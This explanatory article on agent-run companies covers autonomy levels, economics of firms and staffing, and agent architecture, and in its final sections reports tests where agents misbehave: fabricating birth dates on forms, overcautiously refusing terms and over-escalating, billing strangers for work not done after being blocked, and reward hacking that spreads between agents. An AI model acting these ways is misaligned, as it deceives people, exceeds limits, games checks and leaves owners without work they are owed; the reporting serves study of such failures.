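# Companies run by AI agents with people as the fallback: how they work, and what they mean for jobs, accountability and control

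## What an agent-run company is

An agent-run company is a firm in which AI agents decide on and carry out routine operations, and people step in for what the agents cannot do or are not allowed to do. The agents might answer customers, set prices, release software, order stock and pay suppliers. People own the firm, settle the cases the agents hand over, and do the physical work. Since 2025, entrepreneurs, consultants and software companies have given the idea half a dozen names and applied them to very different firms, from some that would have no employees to others that would have thousands.

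An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that is given a goal, tools and memory and takes a series of actions without anyone telling it each step. Its tools are software such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, and its memory is a store of notes and records it can consult later. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never came. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the carrier's tracking record and compares the case with the refund policy. Each result goes back into the model, which picks the next action, until the agent has paid the refund and confirmed that the money went through. If the refund is above the agent's limit, it passes the case to a person, which is called an escalation.

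In an agent-run company, AI agents keep working after the staff go home and pause only on the cases they escalate to people. Most firms that use AI don't work this way. A law firm may give every solicitor an AI assistant that drafts letters and summarises cases, but work still moves forward only when a solicitor asks for something, so it stops when the staff go home. An AI-native company, which its founders designed around AI from the start, is not necessarily agent-run either, because it may still employ many engineers and salespeople in central jobs.

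Human fallback also differs from having a person approve every step. If agents take 1,000 decisions a day and a person must approve each one, the firm saves only the labour of preparing them. If the agents escalate 2% of cases, people decide only 20, but nobody checks the other 980 before they take effect. Firms can combine the two approaches with approval gates, where the software blocks certain actions, such as new contracts or payments above a set sum, until a named person allows them. Unlike escalation that depends on the agent being unsure, a gate works even when the agent fails to identify an action as risky.

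People who work with agents tend to move from approving an agent's actions to acting as its fallback. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. Those users could watch the agent at work, but the fallback person in a company may see nothing until a case reaches them.

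### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers the most useful scale for classifying such arrangements. It defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and names each level after the role the user still has. The last column of the table below extends the scale from a single agent to a whole firm.

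| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | The equivalent in a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Staff with AI assistants |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time | Mixed teams of staff and agents |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Agents run a department; managers comment and redirect |
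| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for blockers, credentials and sign-off on consequential actions | An agent-run company with human fallback |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs and press an off-switch | A company with an owner and nobody for the agents to call |

Feng and colleagues describe how an agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI would behave at different levels of autonomy, with the same model and tools throughout. At level 2, the agent tells the user when it finds a paywalled article, and the user decides whether to pursue it. At level 4, it asks for a password at a login screen, skips anything else it cannot open, and chooses the report's format itself before asking for approval. At level 5, it works around every obstacle alone. The developer therefore chooses the level of autonomy, and can keep a very capable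 agent at level 1 or let a mediocre one run unattended if its task is simple enough. Even as models improve, people in a company stay in the loop until somebody decides to remove them, usually because consulting them takes time and money.

The same paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is roughly the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and little agency. In a firm, giving an agent access to the bank account increases its agency, and letting it use the account without asking increases its autonomy. An owner who is nervous about agents can restrict either.

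The scale is harder to apply to a whole company. A firm's agents may work at different levels, with those answering customers at level 4 and those drafting contracts at level 2. The "user" may also be another agent. A bookkeeping agent that constantly checks with a managing agent would count as a close collaborator, even if no person had seen any of its work. Placing a company on the scale therefore means counting only the involvement of people.

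The difference between levels 4 and 5 is also smaller than it looks. Some AI developers' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn its own revenue as a warning sign, and Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do so after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs none. A company can also be labelled level 4 even if the person who approves its agents' requests doesn't read them. Feng and colleagues propose a more informative test, in which the agent first runs alone and then gets a little more human help at a time until it reaches a set standard, with a record of how much help it needed. The same test could be applied to a firm.

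*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and traces such schemes to the levels of driving automation and to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. Another scheme, by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3, the reverse of the order above, because its labels describe the AI's role, not the user's.

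### The people who remain

Even the boldest versions of the idea leave people in or around the firm, in one of three roles.

The owner sets the company's aims, takes its profits and can shut it down. The owner may be a founder, a parent company or shareholders. The consultancy BCG described a company with no human employees, but still expected human founders to define its mission and take on its fiduciary and signing duties, because no jurisdiction recognised an AI as a legal person.

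The exception handler takes over when an agent fails, is unsure or lacks the authority to act. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) gives the example of a supply chain in which agents run all the logistics while people guide the system, resolve exceptions and manage supplier relationships. Some exceptions need human judgement, while others need a person only because a bank or government office will not deal with software.

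Some people in an agent-run company do physical work, such as stocking shelves, driving vans or repairing machines. BCG expected hybrid firms in which agents make the decisions and people or partly autonomous robots carry them out. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the coming years, describes companies with a human board at the top, human workers at the bottom and effectively no human managers in between, until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. It illustrates how management could be automated before manual work.

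A sole founder who approves the payments and packs the parcels fills all three roles. In a larger firm, different people fill them, with different levels of power and pay. Someone who handles exceptions may be able to grant a refund but have no say over the refund policy. A courier taking instructions from an agent has no share in the profits and may have no one to argue with. So a company's claim that it "keeps humans in the loop" means little unless we know which of these roles those humans fill.

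### Who proposed it, and under what name

An earlier version of the idea was the one-person company, in which the founder still works but has no employees. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had a betting pool with other technology executives on the year the first such company worth a billion dollars would appear.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), removed the founder from daily work too. He imagined a firm in which every worker and manager is an AI, and argued that its main advantage would be the ability to copy its best workers at will. The essay assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and Patel was only 25% confident that it was roughly right. The firm would still have owners, but their position would be awkward, because outside shareholders would have about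 as little information as they do now while the AIs running the company would have all of it.

Microsoft followed in April 2025 with the "frontier firm", which it described as "AI-operated but human-led". It set out three phases, in which AI first assists employees, then joins teams as a "digital colleague", and finally runs entire business processes while people set direction and check in as needed. Only the last phase resembles an agent-run company. But Microsoft used a looser test to count frontier firms in its survey. The test included wide deployment of AI, plans to use agents and a belief that agents matter for returns, so a firm could pass without replacing any employees. By this test, 844 of the 9,037 business leaders surveyed already worked at a frontier firm.

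BCG's "AI-only firm", described in October 2025, is at the other extreme. It is a network of specialised agents under an AI chief executive, with no employees. BCG said no true example existed yet, and expected the first ones in businesses with few physical operations, such as software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing.

"Self-driving company" is the name that Replit, which sells an AI tool for building software, has promoted hardest. *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* (Masad, 2026), posted on 26 October, describes a company in which people define goals, exercise judgement and remain accountable, while agents work within boundaries that set when they can act and when they must seek approval. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, forecast that every Fortune 500 company would be self-driving by the end of 2030. Replit used the same post to launch a product for companies that want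 to become self-driving. It had used the term in July, and by March a start-up called Kortix was advertising "self-driving companies" with a stated mix of 76% agents and 24% humans.

On the definition used here, Replit is an AI-native company with some agent-run parts, although Masad says it has become a self-driving company. In August he told Platformer, in *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, that an agent there can take a reported bug all the way to a proposed fix and that engineers look at code only when it is about to go live, which is close to level 4. But the engineers also spend their days debating what to build and sending agents the next prompt, and Replit is still hiring. The term "self-driving" hides the difference between such a company and one run by agents, because it could mean either of two kinds of car. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Replit's Michele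 Catasta distinguished a supervised car, whose licensed driver may do nothing 99% of the time but must be ready for rare events, from a robotaxi, whose passenger sits in the back.

Start-ups prefer blunter terms that put the number of people at zero. *The Coming Rise of the Zero-Humans Company* was online by March 2025, ComplexDiscovery's *Zero-Person Startups* describes firms without full-time employees or traditional executives, and the makers of Paperclip, a free program for coordinating teams of agents, offer it for "zero-human companies". These terms refer only to employees, since the companies still have an owner. Paperclip's user, for example, assigns the goals and tracks the costs from a dashboard. The critic Jerry Davis prefers the term "algorithmic corporations" in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (2026), and fears that they would exploit workers and manipulate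 prices.

### A worked example: Listen's zero-person business

In July 2026 Listen Labs, which sells customer-research interviews, announced that an intern had built "the first zero-person business". Its own account, *Our intern built the first zero-person business*, gives enough detail to check whether that name is accurate.

The intern told an agent that it was an "autonomous founder-agent" whose goal was to create a viral app, using Listen's interviews to find out what people wanted. Staff added one constraint, that the app should use the new image models. The agent first studied the everyday frustrations of 200 people, drew about ten recurring problems from the study, and built and tested 100 product concepts. The winner was LooksMax, an app that scored users' looks from a photograph. But in testing, 72% found the name off-putting and 78% called a numerical attractiveness score actively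 harmful. The agent turned it into StyleFits, which suggests outfits, haircuts and colours, then cut the price from $5 to $3 for eight reports and made the first one free. In the last week it wrote advertisements and launched them on Meta's platforms. The whole project took two weeks and used 2,000 interviews.

StyleFits took in $1,293 from more than 400 paying customers, but Listen Labs spent $2,000 advertising it. That works out to up to $5 in advertising for each customer, who brought in about $3. These figures exclude the cost of the interviews and of the 163 million tokens (the chunks of text by which model suppliers charge) that the agent used. Listen Labs says StyleFits is not a profitable business.

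When the agent needed a human, it created a task and a member of staff carried it out. Opening the advertising account required a selfie and an identity document, which the agent could not supply. It also could not paste in the live keys for Stripe, which handles payments, or Supabase, which hosts the database. Listen Labs does not record who approved the advertising budget or whether anyone ever refused one of the agent's requests.

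This closely matches level 4, at which an agent turns to its user when it meets a blocker, and Feng and colleagues list missing credentials as one such blocker. Listen Labs was the owner, since it set the goal and supplied the interviews, and its staff handled the exceptions. There was almost no physical work. No one was employed to run the business, but it could not have opened without people. According to the published account, they contributed legal identity and access more than judgement.

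An early study contained a hint that people needed to trust the product before they would pay for it. The agent built LooksMax without acting on this, and added a trust signal only after rediscovering the point several studies later. Listen Labs says a human researcher would have carried the finding forward. At level 3, where an agent consults people as it works, someone might have caught the omission. At level 4, the agent had the wrong priorities, but it had a working app and had not run into a blocker, so it did not ask for help and nobody had reason to look.

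The trial was also short, and Listen Labs' account of it stops soon after the launch. It covers finding a product, building it and selling it to the first few hundred customers, but not refunds, complaints or tax, which a company has to deal with for as long as it trades.

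## Why agents could change how firms are organised

StyleFits could trade without employees partly because it bought its payments, hosting and advertising from other companies. Every firm chooses which work to do itself and which to buy, and economists still explain that choice with an argument almost ninety years old.

### Doing the work inside or buying it

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He pointed out that a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. He argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices, negotiate, and make a separate contract for each exchange. An employer can instead make one contract in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and leave the details until the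 employer knows what is needed.

Organising work inside a firm also costs money, and the cost tends to rise as the firm grows and its managers make more mistakes. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as using the open market or leaving it to another firm. If agents cut both the inside and outside costs, the firm's size depends on the gap that remains between them. Suppose a shop spends £400 a month supervising and correcting its own bookkeeping, and would spend £300 finding, briefing and checking an outside accountant who charges what the bookkeeper earns. The shop hires the accountant. If agents then cut the inside cost to £100 and the outside cost to £150, the shop brings the work back in. If the inside cost falls to £100 but the outside cost falls to £50, the shop keeps using the accountant.

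Coase thought the telephone, too, could make firms larger or smaller. He expected it to enlarge them because it made distant operations easier to organise. In a footnote, he added that it would shrink them if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising work inside the firm.

Agents could make markets cheaper to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that agents may be able to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and keep several negotiations open for months without taking up anyone's time. On its own, this favours small firms that buy most of what they need. But when many people use agents, the costs of using a market can rise for everyone. For example, when AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, employers receive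 far more of them and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Sellers may also respond to constant price comparison by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but Shahidi and colleagues note that this largely failed to happen.

Coordination between agents inside the firm also takes effort. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls the effort of moving information from one agent to the next in a usable form "contextual transaction cost". Summaries drop details, and a reviewing agent has to work out what the previous one relied on. Liu ran commercial models on software repair, questions about long documents, legal review and literature synthesis, with 12 runs for each way of organising the agents. A single agent scored 92 on quality, and a pipeline that planned, solved, reviewed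 and combined the work scored 89. Agents that shared a common store of evidence scored 94, but an index of their coordination overhead was about ten times as high as the single agent's. Twelve runs are too few to separate 92 from 94, and the models were small ones that newer systems have overtaken. The tenfold difference in overhead is harder to dismiss, and it means that dividing work among many agents, as among people, is worthwhile only when the benefits outweigh the extra coordination.

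### Management by exception

Coase's argument explains where a firm stops growing, but not how many people it needs. The most useful model for that second question is one the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, which *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extends to AI. In Garicano's model, workers solve the problems they can and pass the harder ones to a more knowledgeable helper, who does no routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

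Suppose a worker can solve any problem up to difficulty z, and F(z) is the share of problems that are no harder than that. The worker then passes on a share 1 − F(z). Each worker spends one unit of time on a problem, and the helper spends a fraction h of that time on each problem she receives, whether or not she can solve it. With n workers, the problems they pass up take h × n × (1 − F(z)) of her time. She is fully occupied when that equals 1, which gives her span:

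n = 1 / (h(1 − F(z)))

If h is 0.2 and the workers solve 80% of problems, one helper can support 1 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 25 of them. If they solve 98%, she can support 1 / (0.2 × 0.02) = 250. Each percentage point of improvement adds more than the last, so going from 80% to 81% lets her support about one more worker, while going from 98% to 99% lets her support another 250. A small improvement in an agent that is already reliable can therefore change a firm's staffing more than a large improvement in a poor one.

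A span of 250 can mean fewer than 250 agents, because the formula measures time relative to how long a worker takes on a problem. Suppose a human worker takes a day on each case and the helper takes a fifth of a day on each exception. The helper can then handle five exceptions a day, which is enough to back up 250 cases a day at a 98% success rate. That is the output of 250 human workers, or of 25 agents that work ten times as fast.

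The helper's time per case may not stay at 0.2 either. As agents improve, they handle more of the easier exceptions and leave her the hardest. If the last 2% of cases each take her four times as long, her span falls from 250 to just over 60. The formula also assumes that problems arrive at a steady rate and that workers know when they are stuck. The agent behind StyleFits ignored an early finding about customers' trust and didn't ask for help, and the formula would count a mistake like that as a solved problem.

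### Agents that work and agents that only advise

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this model. All the agents have the same knowledge, and firms can rent them in large numbers because computing power is abundant compared with human time. The results depend on whether the agents can only advise people or are autonomous, meaning they can also do the work themselves.

Autonomous AI makes three new kinds of firm possible. Agents can work alone and abandon problems they can't solve. They can do the routine work while a person handles the exceptions, as in an agent-run company with human fallback. Or people can do the routine work and take their questions to an agent. No firm in the model puts agents in both positions, because the agent giving help would know no more than the agent asking for it.

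The pay of a person who backs up agents depends on how much more she knows than they do. Suppose the agents solve 85% of problems, each solved problem is worth 1, and h is 0.5. An agent working alone produces 0.85 on average, so renting one costs 0.85. Someone who can solve every problem can support 1 / (0.5 × 0.15), or about 13.3, agents. Her help raises each agent's output from 0.85 to 1, which adds 2 in total. Firms compete to hire her, so she receives all of that 2, compared with the 1 she would produce working alone.

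The table shows what people at the two ends of the knowledge scale would earn. The figures follow from the model's equations, with values from Ide and Talamàs's illustrations. In these, h is 0.5 and knowledge is spread evenly from people who can solve no problems alone to people who can solve all of them.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
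| Basic AI (solves 42.5%), autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI (solves 85%), autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable workers because they compete with agents for routine work and the best helpers support agents instead of them. Advanced autonomous AI raises these workers' pay above what it would be without AI, because agents can give them good advice. They do best when the AI can only advise. Such an AI has no other use, so its rental price falls to zero and the people it advises keep the whole gain. The most knowledgeable workers have the opposite interest, because autonomous agents can do routine work for them, while an AI that can only advise competes with them for the one job they specialise in.

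People with middling knowledge can lose even when the least and most knowledgeable gain. Someone who knows exactly as much as an autonomous AI always loses, because a firm can rent an agent instead. But total output is higher when AI is autonomous, because banning AI from working independently leaves some computing power idle. A regulator who limits autonomy would give up some output for more equality.

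Better agents don't necessarily create more jobs for exception handlers. In the model, basic autonomous AI moves people from routine work to handling exceptions, but advanced AI moves the least expert exception handlers back to routine work. The few remaining handlers each support a larger team.

These results rest on strong simplifications. The model assumes that knowledge runs along a single scale, so an agent can't be very good at contracts and very bad at spotting forged invoices. It also assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work, which requires more work than people and agents together can do. When Ide and Talamàs instead let computing power exceed the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people still handle its exceptions. The model is most useful for explaining who gains bargaining power inside a firm, and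 can't by itself be used to forecast wages across an economy.

### A workforce of copies

Ide and Talamàs assume that firms can rent any number of identical agents. Dwarkesh Patel, in his essay on fully automated firms, asks what a company could do if those agents were as good as its best people. Hiring and training limit how fast a firm can grow today, because what employees learn from experience stays in their heads. With AI, the company could run a million copies of an engineer as skilled as the best at Google, each with the same judgement and unwritten knowledge. It could spread the cost of training over all the copies, which would make very deep expertise affordable. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and put the copies to work on a thousand projects.

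Patel expects management to change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees filtered reports and attends key meetings, but he can't follow every product and customer. An AI version of him could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would review code, answer customers and negotiate. A central copy, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would absorb what the others had learned. The copies would exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing to one another, so almost nothing would get lost. The company would spend perhaps $100 billion a year on computing for this one role, because a single good strategic decision could be worth billions.

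The essay also borrows an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't multiply until they displace all the others. Branwen answers that companies are made of people, who can't be copied, so even a very good company can't reproduce its culture. A company made of software could do so, and the most successful designs would spread.

In Garicano's terms, Patel expects both limits on a manager's span to disappear, because agents would solve nearly every problem themselves and the time needed to explain one would shrink towards zero. He concludes that firms will probably become much larger, since easier internal communication lets them grow. But Coase compared the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of buying from outsiders, and the same agents would also make buying cheaper. In Liu's runs, agents communicated by passing one another text, at great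 expense, which shows how far today's systems are from communicating without loss. Unlike Patel, Ide and Talamàs assume that some problems always remain beyond AI, so the firms in their model still need people.

### The weakest step

Copying agents raises output only if the work they can't do doesn't hold back the rest. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs* traces the classic account of this problem to the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 named his theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a product has value only if every step goes well, the success rates of the steps multiply. Ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time give a good result about 90% of the time, but if each succeeds 90% of the time, the figure falls to about 35%. If nine steps are perfect and one works half the time, the whole process works half the time.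 If that weak step is getting a permit, even a million copies of the best engineer won't improve the result.

The same arithmetic reduces the spans calculated earlier. If an agent completes 98% of steps without help and each job has ten steps, it needs help an average of 0.2 times per job. If each request takes a helper a fifth of the time a worker spends on a whole job, one helper can support 25 agents, not 250. A firm that measures its agents step by step can badly underestimate how many people it needs.

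In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) analyse what happens when machines take over some of a worker's tasks and the worker can spend more time on the others. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling. The attention she gives to her remaining tasks raises the value of everything the machines do, so her income can rise under partial automation. Automating one task also changes the return to automating the next, so a firm may gain little from handing over tasks one at a time and a great deal from handing over several together. Companies may therefore reorganise in sudden jumps even if agents improve smoothly.

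The order of the steps also affects how often work passes between agents and people. In a ten-step process where agents can do five steps, work changes hands once if those five come first, and nine times if they alternate with steps that need a person. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds, in data on how workers use AI, that the steps AI carries out occur in chains, and that AI does less of the work in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered. The share of tasks that AI could do is therefore a poor guide to whether a firm could become agent-run.

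This objection is strong against firms that automate most of their work but weaker against Patel's imagined firm, which he assumes has no weak steps. For companies being built now, the outcome depends on the last few steps that still need a person, such as opening an advertising account, which Listen's agent could not do alone.

### Knowledge that never reaches the system

Mega-Sundar can absorb only recorded information. Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about central planners in 1945. *AI at Your Side* summarises his argument that no one can gather the knowledge an economy runs on in one place, because it is fragmented, local, often tacit and constantly changing. Khaleej Times quotes him describing it as knowledge "which by its nature cannot enter into statistics". A driver knows which loading bay floods after rain, and a saleswoman can tell from a customer's silence that he is about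 to leave. If neither fact is recorded, a central AI will plan deliveries to the flooded bay and expect another order from the customer.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn tacit local knowledge into a form others can use and lets the centre process much more information. A company that records its sales calls might train a system to notice the silence too. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their work, explains that in their model headquarters gains access to what local decision-makers know and no longer needs to leave the decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this.

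Recording local knowledge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Recording is easiest where work already happens on a screen, so a software company has less unrecorded knowledge than a building firm. Local facts also go out of date, and a central system needs people on the spot to notice and report the changes, which they may have little reason to do. An employee who alone knows how to keep a difficult client happy can bargain with that knowledge, but the firm needs her less once the system has learned it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could also weaken people's incentive to acquire skills, which would leave less local knowledge to record.

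Patel accepts part of Hayek's case. He doesn't expect a single firm to take over the whole economy, because a company's plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. The larger a firm grows, the more easily its plans can drift from what customers want. But profits and losses are a slow test, and they can show that a plan failed without showing the cause, such as a flooded loading bay.

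### When every worker is a copy

Patel counts it as an advantage that a company of copies could act as "the product of a single mind". Its workers would have no private aims and would never misunderstand the strategy, but they would also have no independent opinion of it. In an ordinary firm, an accountant may question an invoice that a buyer approved, because the accountant has different training and has seen different frauds. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If they are copies that miss the same errors, one in ten gets through, however many copies the firm adds.

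Liu calls the appearance of debate among such agents "pseudo-diversity". In a simulation of 8,000 office tasks, a committee of debating agents scored 42 points lower on quality than a single agent. When debate took place in free text, using a single agent was most efficient, even when the agents' errors had little in common. These results depend heavily on how Liu built the simulation, so they illustrate the danger more than they measure it. With more structured communication, groups of five to ten agents became worthwhile. Liu also recommends giving agents different models, tools and sources of evidence so that they make different mistakes.

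Competition may push firms the other way. Ide and Talamàs find that if several AI models need similar amounts of computing power, firms will use only the most advanced one. Each firm has good reason to choose the best model, but it may then share the blind spots of its competitors, suppliers and auditors. *Looking back from 2041* imagines whole countries where most companies depend on the same management software, and some researchers fear an event that would set off errors in all those companies at once.

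A human fallback can supply some of the independence that agents sharing a model lack, since a person doesn't share the model's training. But when every agent confidently makes the same mistake, none of them escalates it, so the person who might have noticed it never gets to review it.

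## How agents carry out a company's work, and how they score in tests

Copies of one model can all make the same mistake, but the software around the model also affects whether that mistake reaches a customer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans the work. The harness turns the model's text into real actions and returns the results to the model, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services. Together, these parts let the agent repeatedly plan, act and observe the results until it finishes or gets stuck.

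### One job from start to finish

Suppose the owner of an online print shop wants 40 extra orders for concert programmes next month. She enters the goal, a budget of £600 and two rules: no marketing emails to strangers, and no payment above £100 without her approval. The harness passes these to a coordinating agent, which splits the job into building a new web page, running an advertising campaign and looking for cheaper paper. The agent puts each task on a shared list with a deadline and a share of the budget.

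Specialist agents then pick up the tasks. They are often the same model with different instructions and tools. The coding agent can change the website but has no access to money, while the purchasing agent has an email account and a payment card. After emailing three paper merchants, the purchasing agent has nothing to do until one replies, so it saves a note of what it asked, sets a time to resume and stops.

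The next morning the harness starts the agent again. The model has kept nothing from the day before, so the agent reads its notes. It then checks the inbox and finds an offer of paper for £140. The approval gate blocks the payment and sends the owner a request. She approves it from her phone, the card payment goes through, and the log records the quote, the request, her name and the time.

The owner's payment limit protects her better than her ban on marketing emails. Software enforces the limit, so the agent can't make a £140 payment whatever it concludes, though it could try two payments of £70 unless the software adds them up. The ban is only a sentence in the agent's instructions. She could enforce it too, by letting the agent email only approved addresses, but then it couldn't approach a new merchant. Masad says keeping AI "in a cage" or letting it loose is a false choice, and that Replit's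 engineers now spend time hardening the systems their agents depend on so that they can delegate more. Replit sells software for this purpose. In the print shop, at least, the owner does give something up with each extra restriction.

Existing systems have most of these parts. Paperclip, for example, has a dashboard for the owner. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, has a platform called Pion for autonomous companies. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business on Pion gets a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent can start sub-agents.

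Mistakes in the shared records can mislead later agents. Liu warns that agents treat compressed summaries as authoritative and that a shared memory can preserve an error as easily as a useful result. If the purchasing agent notes "merchant delivers in two days" when the merchant said "usually two days", the advertising agent may promise customers a date the shop can't meet.

In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) ran a simulated firm of AI agents through nine periods between 1990 and 2040, carrying lessons from each period forward in a shared "Playbook". In three runs, the Playbook held lessons about markets and technology or about buyers, and the firm changed its identity at all eight transitions. In the fourth, it held only lessons about how to validate ideas, and the firm changed its identity three times. This firm also had a separate critic agent, which set numerical conditions for stopping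 every project. The firm ran small trials for fifty simulated years and never built a product, but it got the highest scores because the scoring rewarded discipline and didn't measure whether the firm had reached the valuable part of the market. There were only four runs, and the same model played and judged the firm in each, so this is closer to a case study than a measurement. But it's a plausible warning to an owner who adds a reviewing agent and then judges the company by how few mistakes it makes.

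### Where agents go wrong

Early agents lost track of long jobs. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine, and every model broke down in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into what the paper calls "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so running out of memory does not seem to explain them.

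A rule has the same problem as an order, because the agent may read it once at the start and then process thousands of messages about other things. Better tools for notes and reminders help, and in the current version of the test the leading models keep working steadily for the whole simulated year. Some agents now stop working instead. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that when the start-up gave seven models a computer each for 72 hours, almost all of them set themselves to sleep for most of that time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. An agent that sets its own wake-up times can leave a business unattended without breaking any rule.

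Agents also guess at information they should ask for. On Pion, Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was overly cautious. It wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a test that allowed none. Faisal describes Neon as the most independent of the three because it finished tasks that the others tried to pass to a person. An owner who counted only requests for help would have preferred Neon and missed the made-up birth dates.

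Pressure from customers, or from the goal itself, can push an agent into bad decisions. In Project Vend, Anthropic let an AI run a shop in its office, and staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Bottleneck Labs told its seven agents to "make as much money as possible". One of them, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the service providers blocked its email account. It then switched to sending invoices through Stripe and billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once.

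### Cheating that spreads between agents

Each of these failures began with a single agent, but agents in a company also read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when some of that work is dishonest. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the design and predictions of each in advance.

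Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct solution always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

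When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which software labelled "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions that any manager might write, which explained that passing code would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it, so the shared instructions caused a correlated failure.

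When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% for another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so these results don't show that one company's models are safe.

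Catching the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. So agents can't have copied the cheat only because it seemed to be allowed. The record also showed them a method that worked, when every honest attempt had failed.

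Warnings worked much better if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had left the cheat unlabelled, and 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. In another experiment, with no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

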